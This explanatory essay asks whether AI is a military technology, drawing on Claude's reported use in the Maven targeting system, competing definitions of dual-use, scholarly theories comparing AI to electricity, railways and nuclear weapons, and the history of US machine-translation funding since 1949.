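# Is AI a Military Technology? Machine Translation, Drones, Targeting Systems and the Rules for Dual-Use AI

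## What makes a technology military, civilian or dual-use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which normally takes human intelligence, such as translating a text, recognising an object in a photograph or summarising a long document. Businesses, governments and armed forces all use it, and armed forces often buy the same products as everyone else. Claude, a system made by the American company Anthropic that reads and writes text, can do the same job for civilian and military users. A lawyer can give it a supply contract and ask for the main obligations, the deadlines and anything odd. A targeting officer, who finds and proposes targets for an armed force to attack, can give it an intelligence report and ask for the locations, the units and anything that has changed since last week.

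Claude has had both civilian and military customers. Freshfields (2026), an international law firm, announced in April that it uses Claude daily on client matters, through a platform with 5,700 users. Freshfields and Anthropic, Claude's developer, are building tools for legal work, including contract review, according to Szaniszlo's *Freshfields and Anthropic partner up to build legal AI tools*. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the US Defense Department ran Claude inside Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence from many sources and that American forces used to help find and strike targets in the war in Iran. A BBC story in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), reports that Claude analyzed intelligence data there. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson,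 lists Claude among the language models that raised the number of targets Maven could process in a day.

The department has since dropped Claude, after a dispute over limits that Anthropic wanted in its contract. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a senior official saying that Maven's users now work with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. These are also commercial products, so the overlap between military and civilian use remains. Google's Gemini is used in both settings too. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, lists it on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for all its staff, and Freshfields (2026) announced that more than 5,000 people at the firm use tools built on Gemini.

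### What "dual-use" means

Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. The European Union's legal definition, which EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls* summarises, is slightly broader because it includes anything that *can* serve both.

Other writers define "dual-use" differently. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term to the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to the US Congress, which they say coined it in the 1990s to make the point that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. They adopt a much broader definition, under which a technology is dual-use if somebody made it for a good purpose and somebody else could use it for a harmful one, whether or not an army is involved. Knight's *Dual Use Technology* limits the term to tools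 that began in the military and later found a commercial market, which would exclude Claude. MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model*, written for start-up founders, says the term has no clear and useful definition and recommends that founders treat "dual-use" as a business strategy for selling to both military and commercial markets.

These people are not really disagreeing about any particular technology. The EU's lawmakers care about what an item can do, Knight about where it came from, MIT about who will buy it. *Military* and *civilian* have the same trouble. Someone who calls a technology military may be answering any of four questions:

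1. Who paid for it?
2. What did its makers design it for?
3. Who uses it?
4. What can it do?

People easily confuse who funded a technology, or who uses it, with what it is good for. When they hear that the Pentagon funded some research, they often assume the result is good for military purposes. Use by the army doesn't make a technology specifically military either, since the army also uses a great many spreadsheets.

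### GPS and nuclear reactors

The Global Positioning System (GPS) shows that a technology can be military by some criteria and not by others. The US Department of Defense developed it, as the encyclopedia article *Dual-use technology* notes, and designed it so that troops, ships, aircraft and weapons could fix their position anywhere on Earth. GPS is therefore military in its funding and design, but the overwhelming majority of its users are civilians with phones and cars. Its capability is not specific to military or civilian use, because a receiver calculates its position from the satellites' timing signals in the same way in a delivery van and in a missile. The US government could still treat military and civilian users differently, and until 2000 it deliberately degraded the signal available to civilians.

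Nuclear reactors are harder to classify, because the answers vary from one reactor to the next. The British government built Calder Hall, which began supplying the national grid in 1956, chiefly to make plutonium for bombs. An electricity company that puts up a power station today pays for it, designs it and runs it for civilian reasons. On capability, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points to a physical difference between civilian and military use. Civilian power stations run on low-enriched uranium, while a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. (Enrichment raises the share of the uranium atoms that split most readily.) Inspectors can measure enrichment, but a reactor burning ordinary fuel also produces some plutonium, which a determined government could extract. That may be one reason why official definitions go beyond ordinary civil and military use. The Luxembourg government's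 definition, in Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, expressly includes goods that have non-explosive uses and could also help in making a nuclear weapon.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that AI has no counterpart to enrichment. It describes military and civilian AI as one technology in two settings, and concludes that no rule could restrict the first while permitting the second. That seems about right for Claude and its two documents, but it is less obvious that it holds for every AI system. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026), a study of research funding in Estonia, treats dual use as a relation that depends on what a technology can do, the organisation that has it and the problem that organisation wants to solve. If that is correct, the question is when a general tool becomes fitted to a military problem, and answering it requires some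 vocabulary.

### Models, training and weights

An AI model is software that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a summary. Programmers once wrote the rules for this by hand, in the form "if this, then that". *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024) notes that hand-written rules are the basis of missile guidance and autopilots, so armed forces had automation long before the present wave of AI. Most of what people now call AI learns from examples instead.

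Developers train a model by giving it examples. For each example, a program measures how far the model's output is from the right one, then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the next attempt is slightly closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The final numbers are the model weights, and together with the model's design they make up the working model. Anyone with a copy of both and enough computing power can run the model for purposes its developers never considered.

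Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced Maven Smart System, started with computer vision, which is software that finds and labels things in images or video. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, people labelled at least 4 million images of military objects, such as warships, to train its software. Software that sorts holiday photographs learns in the same way. The military purpose comes from the training data, since few customers outside defence would pay for a collection of labelled warships.

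A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text and can translate, summarise, answer questions and write. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are all large language models, though they now handle images as well. Developers build such models without any one job in mind. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, calls Claude a "foundation model" for this reason, and Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* contrasts foundation models with older ones that could do only a single task, such as recognising images. Customers can specialise a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular task. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts, and an army might fine-tune the same model on its old intelligence reports. The two copies would start with identical weights and end with different ones, and each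 would be designed for a particular task, unlike the original.

The claim that military and civilian AI are identical is strongest for a general model as its developer released it. The claim weakens as an army adds labelled targets, fine-tuning, drone and satellite feeds, and a link to a weapon.

### Advising on an attack and carrying one out

What an armed force builds around a model matters most at the boundary between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that gathers information and proposes options, while a person formally decides. A targeting system is a decision-support system that people use to find, rank or assign targets for attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

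*Project Maven* describes the Maven Smart System's screen, which outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and places that must not be struck in blue. The system can also pass a person's decision to fire directly to a weapon. This involves it very closely in killing, but it is still decision support under the definitions above because a person makes the decision.

The line between human-controlled and autonomous weapons is not always clear. Madhavan and Sahu describe three arrangements. A human "in the loop" makes every final decision, a human "on the loop" watches the machine and can step in, and with a human "out of the loop" the machine acts alone. An "on the loop" weapon attacks unless somebody stops it, so it already counts as autonomous. Manson told GZERO Media that the work leading up to each decision now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to check it.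 If she is right, a person can formally approve a strike without having decided very much.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that objections to one type of military AI often don't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. They sort military AI into four broad groups: decision support, weapons, support for operations (such as logistics) and the paperwork of running a large institution.

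*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), focuses on everything in a military operation that happens before anyone selects and engages a target. Grand-Clément compiled a longer list of 18 tasks from the literature and from interviews and a workshop with experts, and examined what AI could do for each.

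| Area | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | 8 | analysing targets, choosing weapons, estimating harm to civilians, planning for contingencies |
| Information management | 7 | combining sensor data, analysing terrain, summarising key points, passing information up and down the chain of command |
| Logistics | 2 | moving people and equipment, monitoring their condition |
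| Training | 1 | instruction and simulation |

Grand-Clément deliberately left weapons out of her list of 18 uses, so it shows the range of other military work but not the share that weapons take. She also left out payroll, personnel management and medical care, so the full range is wider than her list suggests. Her list covers what was technically feasible, whether or not armies had adopted it. With those limits, her list and the four groups of Wood and colleagues support the modest claim that most military AI, counted by kinds of work, is not a weapon. The answer could be different if we counted by money or by number of systems.

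An AI system that is not a weapon can still contribute directly to strikes. The first four tasks on Grand-Clément's list are analysing targets, choosing weapons, assessing their effects and estimating collateral damage, and all four feed directly into strikes. She suspects that decision-makers may find AI in these earlier tasks less controversial partly because it is less visible there. Her thirteenth task is to synthesise the key points of an analysis. Among the things AI could already do for this task in 2023, she lists automatic summaries, which is also what the lawyer in the opening example asked for.

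Maven has meanwhile spread in the opposite direction, from targeting to office work. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that it has replaced several older data analysis systems, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief on its use for logistics, readiness and budgeting. One officer may use Maven to work on a budget while another uses it to work on a target list, and "targeting system" fairly describes only the second use.

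### Rules and evidence

Governments and companies have four main instruments for dealing with this kind of technology. A control list is a government's list of items, defined by their technical features, that need an export licence. An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on who will use an item or for what, whatever its technical features. A usage policy is a company's terms on what customers may do with its model. A weapons review is a state's check, before it adopts a new weapon, that the weapon can be used lawfully.

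Each kind of evidence about military AI helps answer some of the four questions better than others. Theory alone answers none of them, but scholars use it to argue about which question should decide the label. Funding records show who paid, and grant documents often state what the sponsor hoped to get, which may be quite different from what the researchers made. Technical papers and patents provide evidence of design and capability, though a patent can describe a use nobody ever developed.

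The evidence on who uses a system, and for what, is mostly journalism and official statements. Much of the subject is secret, and Wood and colleagues warn that reporters often seem to repeat the marketing of Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, without much scrutiny. Tests measure what a system can do under test conditions. Casualty records come from real fighting, but they reflect a whole operation, including the orders and the intelligence, so it is hard to isolate the software's part in them. Laws and court rulings show which of the four answers officials and judges treat as decisive, but a government can list an item as dual-use even if no army has ever used it.

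## Theories of whether AI is a military technology

Scholars who debate whether AI is a military technology usually compare it with an older technology, most often electricity, railways or nuclear weapons. The choice of comparison matters because armed forces adopted each of these in a very different way.

### AI as the new electricity

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, calls AI "the ultimate enabler", meaning that it has many uses and goes into many other technologies, whereas a missile has one use. His example is image recognition, which is used to tag holiday photographs, identify products in shops and analyse drone video for Project Maven. He contrasts this with stealth, the techniques for hiding aircraft from radar, which in his view has a fundamentally military purpose.

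*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) develops the comparison with electricity into a theory that makes predictions. It starts from the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of an economy and changes many activities. Such a technology keeps improving for a long time, and its full benefits come only after related technologies have changed too. Factories, for example, needed new machine tools before each machine could run on its own electric motor. Ding and Dafoe argue that every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but some dual-use technologies have too narrow a range of uses to qualify as general-purpose. Armies and airlines both use aircraft engines, which have improved enormously, but these engines have few uses beyond powering aircraft.

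Ding and Dafoe make four claims about what happens when such a technology reaches the armed forces:

1. The effects are broad. Armies find a great many uses for it, not just new weapons.
2. Some effects are indirect. The technology makes factories more productive, and productive factories turn out more and better arms.
3. The largest effects come late, because people first have to learn new skills and reorganise their work.
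4. Armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology gain the most.

They test these claims on electricity, mainly from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. People at the time expected electrical weapons, and one publication in 1896 predicted rays of destruction, which never appeared. Armies instead got searchlights, telephones, wireless telegraphy and electrically fired guns. On dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship, electrical range finders and communications allowed central control of the heavy guns at long range. Electricity also made mass production possible, which mattered a great deal in both world wars. These changes took decades. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

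The evidence for the fourth claim is a comparison of Britain with Russia. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised industry, and in 1904 it jammed Japanese radio, an early use of electronic warfare. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans had access to detailed Russian communications and marching orders, and took 100,000 prisoners.

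Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Tannenberg could be explained by Russia being poorer than Britain and probably behind in everything. Submarines arrived at about the same time but had few civilian uses, and Russia did better with them than general backwardness would suggest. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant vessels, against 15 for British submarines. A navy could run submarines with a small group of specialists, but electrifying an army required electricians everywhere, and civilian firms paid them better. Before the war, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

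The design is clever, but the evidence is thin. The study covers one general-purpose technology and relies heavily on two countries, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. The submarines are also a poor control, because a diesel-electric submarine is partly an electrical machine. The comparison is therefore between electrifying a few vessels and electrifying a whole army. That fits the theory reasonably well, since Ding and Dafoe expect a country with weak industry to manage isolated successes.

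Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about who benefits from military AI. Horowitz expected that if military algorithms stayed close to commercial ones, they would spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring the technology is not enough, just as buying one dynamo does not electrify an army. Both views could be right about different stages of adoption, since an army can download a set of model weights in an afternoon but would still need engineers to fit the model to a few hundred military jobs. Horowitz also thought it plausible that the most important military uses of AI would not be dual-use, in which case they would come out of defence research and rivals would struggle to copy them.

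Recent events challenge the third claim, about delay, more than the others. Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the machine learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, it might not have its full military effect until around the 2050s. But American forces were already using language models in Maven during the war in Iran. Ding and Dafoe could answer that first use is not widespread adoption, as Russia's radio jamming showed. That's fair, but it also means nobody will know for a long time whether the prediction has failed.

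They have more support on breadth. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) looks for AI's effects in three areas, only the first of which is about fighting: deterrence and the use of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand its situation and adapt.

The electricity comparison doesn't determine whether a particular product is a military technology. Electricity is not a weapon, but a dreadnought's fire-control system depended on it and was plainly military equipment. One can accept everything Horowitz says about AI in general and still call a targeting system a military technology.

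### Is AI violent by design?

In *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, Bächle and Bareis think "dual-use" is too mild a term. Their argument is more qualified than the title suggests. They accept that every technology is ambiguous and that AI can serve medicine, research and education, but they claim that digital, networked and AI-enabled technologies have a "particularly harmful and violent potential".

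One reason given for calling AI a violent technology is its universality. People can use a chatbot to look things up, as an assistant or as a substitute for company, and nobody can predict all its uses, some of which will be military. This is true of ordinary software too. The developers of a database can't know whether it will hold library loans or bombing targets. If universality made a technology violent, general-purpose computers would have been violent from the beginning. A tool with unpredictable harmful uses also has unpredictable helpful ones.

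Another reason for calling AI a military technology is machine autonomy. AI lets armed forces split an attack into steps, such as identifying, tracking and engaging an enemy, and automate each one. This distinguishes some AI from a spreadsheet, but not from older military automation such as landmines, which also attack without a human decision. The argument doesn't apply to a translation model that nobody has connected to a weapon. The essay's standfirst also describes these machines as "globally networked", which is true of email as well.

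For most of the history of computing, software could not pick out a lorry or a person in an arbitrary scene, so a person had to. Machine learning made this possible for software, which removed a practical limit on how much of an attack a machine could carry out. Bareis and Bächle come close to this argument in the introduction to their book *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, where they write that military target selection is "almost indistinguishable" from the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. They add that weapons made largely of software spread more easily, often as downloads, and are harder to trace.

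These are good reasons to worry about how quickly people can convert civilian AI to military use, but not to stop calling it dual-use. If targeting software and a film recommender are nearly the same thing, the technology is clearly dual-use. "Violent by design" should mean that the designers aimed at violence, and the makers of a film recommender did not. In their 2024 introduction, Bareis and Bächle also point out that conventional firearms were still causing more harm than AI-assisted military technology, with 48,830 gun deaths in the United States in 2021 alone.

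### Telling the military version apart

If civilian and military AI are so alike, governments should find it hard to agree on limits to military AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why, with a theory that applies to far more than AI. Vaynman and Volpe argue that almost every technology is dual-use, so the label alone is little help to negotiators, and they rate technologies on two scales instead.

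The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

Each scale creates a different problem for arms control (agreements between states to limit weapons). When the military and civilian versions look alike, a government needs closer inspections to detect cheating. When the technology is widespread, an inspector who comes to look at one weapon learns more about other weapons and commercial secrets. A technology with both problems is in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating reveals more than a government will accept.

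They tested this on 24 weapons technologies. Some moved from one category to another over the years, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970; best prospects for agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft; states limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology; states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow field | 5 cases, including drones since 2006 and cyber weapons; the dead zone |

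Long-range rockets show how the mechanism works. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted to inspect missile sites and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and facilities for missiles and spacecraft. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s both countries were putting missiles in underground silos and launching spacecraft from open pads. American analysts could now tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in that decade's arms talks.

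The cases in the dead zone fit the theory less well. One of its five technologies is biotechnology, and states did sign a treaty banning biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count this in favour of their theory because the treaty has serious verification problems, which seems a little generous. Another is motor vehicles, and it isn't clear how much anyone wanted to limit those. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that many other things affect whether states reach agreement, and say they are trying to isolate the effect of technology.

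Vaynman and Volpe do not include AI among their 29 cases, but in their conclusion they predict that its military uses will be hard to distinguish from civilian ones, that it will be very widely used, and that controls on military AI will therefore fail. They also deliberately excluded any technology that can only support or improve weapons, such as communications and code-breaking. That exclusion would cover translation software, and probably a targeting system too, since it destroys nothing by itself.

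It is still useful to classify such systems. The classifications below are the writer's own, though Vaynman and Volpe give drones from 2006 onward the same rating.

| Technology | Can an outsider tell the military version apart? | How widely do people use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation software | No. The same weights can translate a contract or an intercepted message | Very widely, in civilian and military life |
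| Small drones | Rarely. Ukrainian forces have attached grenades to civilian models | Very widely, in civilian and military life |
| Targeting systems | Not from outside, but easily from inside, where the target lists and links to weapons are | Widely in some armed forces. Civilians use the components but have little need for the whole |

Targeting systems are by far the most military of the three technologies in design and use, but a treaty limiting them would be almost as hard to verify as one limiting translation software. In satellite images, a targeting system can look like a building full of servers. An inspector who saw enough to confirm what the system was for would also see the intelligence that went into it. The difficulty of verifying limits on a technology is therefore a poor guide to whether it is military.

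In their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make military and civilian technology even harder to tell apart if governments do nothing. A warship without a crew, for instance, doesn't need the crew compartments that help identify warships. But they argue that policy can make the distinction clearer, as the decision to put missiles in silos did. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military AI to run on separate hardware or carry a digital watermark, and make this a condition of sharing military technology with other countries.

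The silo is an encouraging precedent but perhaps not a very close one. Governments had their own reason to keep using silos, which protected their missiles from attack, and anyone with a satellite could see them. A watermark identifies only the systems whose owners chose to mark them. A government that wanted to hide a military system would leave the mark off, and detecting the system would take the kind of inspection that governments refuse. The proposal does include regular audits, but these would again risk exposing secrets. Separate hardware looks more promising because it is physical. In their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe suggested regulating what states do with such technology instead of what they possess. The drawback, as they say, is that others can respond only after the damage is done.

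### Railways and nuclear weapons

Zeng (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence's Martial Turn*, describes two ways a technology becomes military. In militarisation, armed forces improve their transport, supplies or communications by adopting something that civilians already find useful. In weaponisation, a state turns a scientific principle directly into a weapon. Zeng distinguishes the two by what drove the technology's development, who controlled it, and whether it affects war indirectly or directly.

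Railways took the first route. Steam locomotives served mines and industry from 1804, but it was the 1830s before the economist Friedrich List proposed using railways to move armies. In 1846 Prussia moved 14,500 soldiers by rail in two days to put down an uprising, and in 1866 it used its superior network to mobilise 197,000 men against Austria. Its rivals then caught up. France had four lines to its frontier with Germany in 1870 and 16 by 1913. In the First World War, railways supplied enormous armies on both sides, which helped prolong the stalemate.

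Nuclear technology was developed first for weapons and later for civilian power stations. The US government began the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb and kept the work secret. It tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed two Japanese cities the following month.

Zeng classes AI with the railways because private companies develop it, mostly for civilian customers, and armed forces then adapt it to speed up decisions, manage supplies and improve existing weapons. But Zeng thinks AI goes further than railways, which help carry out a general's plan, because it imitates some of the judgement needed to make the plan. Zeng's main worry is nuclear command, where people might act on a machine's recommendation without understanding it, and an adversary would not know whether a person or a machine had decided on a move.

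Sources again differ on what "dual-use" means. Zeng gives nuclear technology as the model of low dual-use potential, while Vaynman and Volpe find its military and civilian uses hard to distinguish on all four of their criteria, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Both are right by their own definitions, because Zeng considers who developed the technology and why, and Vaynman and Volpe consider what an inspector could tell by looking.

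The railway story is probably compatible with Ding and Dafoe's argument, even though Prussia's lead disappeared while Russia's electrical lag persisted. France could build railways as well as Germany could, so it had the civilian industry that Ding and Dafoe consider necessary. If so, AI would narrow the gaps between countries with strong AI industries and leave the others behind.

Zeng's two examples are opposite extremes, and this weakness is harder to fix. GPS fits neither route, since it began as a military project and ended up in phones. A technology can also start on one route and end up near the other. Armies eventually mounted heavy guns on railway wagons, and a drone that chooses its own target is arguably a new kind of weapon even if all its parts were bought commercially. Autonomous weapons therefore cast some doubt on Zeng's claim that AI improves existing weapons without creating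 new ones.

### What would count as an answer

Theories are useful here mainly for showing which facts would matter. Horowitz and Ding and Dafoe all expect weapons that contain AI, so another such weapon is no evidence against them. It would count heavily against Ding and Dafoe if an army with hardly any civilian AI industry to draw on used AI as widely and as well as the leading armies do. Vaynman and Volpe's forecast would fail if rival states agreed on limits to military AI and could check compliance. The strong claim in the title of Bächle and Bareis's essay is the hardest to support with a list of military uses, because they would need to show that a general model is violent before any army has trained it further or connected it to anything.

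No theory can establish what the systems do in practice. Comparing AI with electricity can't show how often a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, or whether an officer reads the intelligence before approving a strike. Some of the theories also depend on factual claims that need checking. Zeng groups AI with the railways partly because, in Zeng's account, civilian markets have driven AI's development from the start. That claim can be tested against the record of who paid for the early research.

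## Who paid for machine translation: the funding record since 1949

Up to 1965, the US armed forces and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) supplied about two thirds of the US government's money for machine translation, the use of computers to translate text. Zeng's claim that civilian markets have driven AI from the start is therefore wrong for this field. But the idea of machine translation came from a man at a private charity, and a company developed the design behind today's language models.

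### From Weaver's letter to the Georgetown demonstration

In March 1947 Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences programme of the Rockefeller Foundation, asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener whether a computer could translate. Weaver (1947) gave a peaceful reason for asking. UNESCO, the cultural organisation of the United Nations, was appalled at the size of its translation job. His method came from the war. He had guessed that code-breakers had machines that could solve a message even when nobody knew what language it was in, and he suggested treating a Russian article as English in code. Wiener thought the idea premature.

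Two years later, Weaver (1949), in *Translation*, set out several ways to attempt it. One was to use context. Someone who sees only the word "fast" can't tell whether it means rapid or motionless, but enough words on either side will make the meaning clear, and Weaver wanted researchers to find out how many were needed. He also proposed a statistical approach. He thought perfect translation was almost surely impossible, but that a process with a known rate of error was possible.

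At first hardly anyone would pay for machine translation research. Loomis (1951) surveyed the field for Weaver in *Mechanical Translation* and found that a group in Los Angeles had stopped formal work when its money ran out. RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force, had no money for the subject either, and felt that such funds could not properly come from the government. According to Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017), Weaver sponsored a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1952, where a Defense Department official said he expected his department and other agencies to pay for projects.

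One of the guests was Léon Dostert, head of Georgetown University's language institute, who had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and had worked for the CIA's predecessor. He arrived sceptical but left enthusiastic, and persuaded IBM to join him in a public demonstration, held at the company's New York headquarters on 7 January 1954. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains that Dostert chose Russian for political reasons, because officials in Washington worried about how little they knew of the Soviet Union.

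The program had a vocabulary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately, and six rules. Under five of the rules, the computer checked the codes attached to neighbouring items. Under the sixth, it used the first English equivalent and kept the word order. The stem *ugl-* could mean "angle" or "coal", so the computer checked the ending and printed "angle" for *ugla* and "coal" for *uglya*. Another rule reversed the Russian *gyeneral mayor* to give "major general". The program never chose between more than two English equivalents, and the sentences included no negatives or questions.

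In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs the list of more than 60 sentences. Most are about chemistry, such as making starch from potatoes or TNT from coal. Some are military, such as those about troops lining up in wedge formation and a commander getting information by telegraph, and one is about Vladimir appearing for work late in the morning. The system used the same six rules to translate all of them. Hutchins thinks that the chemistry sentences were a fair test of a very narrow system, but that the team wrote dictionary entries specially for the others.

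Dostert wanted to attract funding, which took him more than two years. The first official grant for further work at Georgetown came in June 1956, nominally from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main civilian sponsor of basic research. Hutchins writes that the money was really the CIA's, but according to the grant records, $35,000 came from the NSF and $65,000 from the CIA through the NSF. The CIA provided about 94% of the funding over the life of the project. The demonstration also impressed Soviet scientists, and the KGB was soon supporting machine translation in Moscow.

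### The Air Force's translating machines

The Air Force became the largest sponsor, mainly through its Rome Air Development Center, a laboratory in New York State. The centre supported an early statistical study, *Stochastic Methods of Machine Translation* (1956), in which King and Wieselman noted that a person guessing the next word of an unfamiliar sentence is right about half the time, and asked how a machine could use this. Developers now train large language models by having them guess the next word.

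The machine the centre built was less ambitious. *The USAF Automatic Language Translator, Mark I* (Shiner, 1958) described it as a mechanised dictionary, with room for extra circuits to deal with grammar and meaning. It kept its word list in a "photoscopic" store, a forerunner of the laser disc. Macdonald (1960) reported a belief that its successor, the Mark II, would alone handle all the translation the US government was then known to need.

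The Mark II went into full operation in February 1964 at the Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, an Air Force intelligence unit that studied other countries' technology. The best account of its performance is in *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the National Academy of Sciences had set up to advise the sponsors. The machine translated about 100,000 Russian words a day, but people had to correct the English, and an average document took 109 days from start to finish. It cost about $36 per thousand words. A government service that used freelance translators charged $16 for better translations.

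The Army wanted to use machine translation closer to the battlefield. Winfred Lehmann, who directed the translation project at the University of Texas, received more than $300,000 from an Army signals laboratory. Lehmann recalls in *Early Years* that the Army was planning a computer called Moby Dick for its division headquarters, with translation as one of its functions.

### Where the money came from

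The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to the ALPAC report, puts total funding at $19,806,696, most of it from the ten years to 1965.

| Sponsor | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | $9,613,000 | 48.5% |
| Army | $1,322,000 | 6.7% |
| Navy | $971,600 | 4.9% |
| CIA | $1,314,869 | 6.6% |
| National Science Foundation | $6,585,227 | 33.2% |

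The three armed services paid $11,906,600, which was the Defense Department's entire contribution and 60% of the total. With the CIA included, defence and intelligence paid 67%. The Air Force alone paid about 49%, more than the foundation and the CIA combined.

These figures are estimates. ALPAC called them the best available, but warned that the totals could differ depending on how much related computing work was counted and whether the cost of running the Air Force's translation facility was included. Each sponsor decided for itself what counted as machine translation research. The foundation listed each grant to the dollar. The Air Force, which provided the most money, gave only a round sum for each year and named no recipients, so its figures are the hardest for outsiders to check.

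Some money may also be counted twice or left out. The CIA, the Air Force and the Navy passed $623,000 through the foundation, and the appendix lists this separately from the foundation's own spending. Some of it may already be in the Air Force's yearly sums. If none of it is, adding it raises the share from defence and intelligence only from 67% to 68%.

Hutchins (1996) raises a more serious objection in *ALPAC*, arguing that American agencies probably spent only $12–13 million on machine translation research in the United States. He excludes the conferences, the cost of the committee itself, a grant to a British group and nearly $1.4 million for linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania that people even then did not consider directly related. He also thinks that up to two thirds of the Air Force's money may have gone to developing computer equipment. Excluding all of this would leave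 defence and intelligence with a share of about 57%, still a majority but a much less impressive one. Excluding the equipment is debatable when the question is who paid, since the Air Force wanted it for translation.

The appendix covers only US government spending, so it leaves out anything companies and foundations spent, such as IBM's contribution to the 1954 demonstration.

### What the committee concluded

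ALPAC found no useful machine translation of general scientific text and "no immediate or predictable prospect" of any. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also found no shortage of translators for machines to relieve. The freelance service had about 4,000 under contract and used some 300 in an average month.

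ALPAC judged the research as a practical tool because that was mostly what the sponsors had wanted. It also recommended supporting the computer study of language as a science, and its chairman, John Pierce, suggested funding that work at $2.5–3 million a year, preferably through the National Science Foundation. That was more than the government had been spending each year on machine translation. If officials had followed this advice, they would have moved the field from mostly military to civilian funding without shrinking it.

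They did not, and Hutchins describes the effect as an end to substantial American funding for about twenty years. But the decline had started before the committee reported. The CIA's grants to Georgetown ran out in 1963, and the Air Force's spending fell from $2,045,000 in 1964 to $680,000 in 1965. Hutchins also thinks ALPAC was unfair to compare the output of general systems with the 1954 sentences, which the Georgetown team had picked to suit their program, and to conclude that the earlier results were more readable.

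The Rome Air Development Center kept funding machine translation anyway. Lehmann credits Zbigniew Pankowicz, an official there, with keeping the technology from vanishing by finding money for the Texas group and for LOGOS, a system first used to translate American military manuals into Vietnamese. Lehmann was a grateful recipient, so he may exaggerate, but other records support him. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, applied to the centre at the end of 1965 and won funding for a new program called SYSTRAN. Toma (1997) says that the Air Force installed it in January 1969 and that it was ten times faster than the Mark II. *Optimization of SYSTRAN System*, by Toma, Kozilik and Perwin, describes another year's work for the centre that began in October 1970.

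The Air Force kept its translating machine while most of the researchers lost their grants. Slocum (1985) wrote that the US government was funding no machine translation, at a time when Japan and European governments were subsidising it heavily. Yet the intelligence unit in Ohio never stopped using machine translation. Pedtke (1997), who worked for the unit's successor, reported that large-scale production continued more than three decades after the Mark II arrived.

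### DARPA pays for language again

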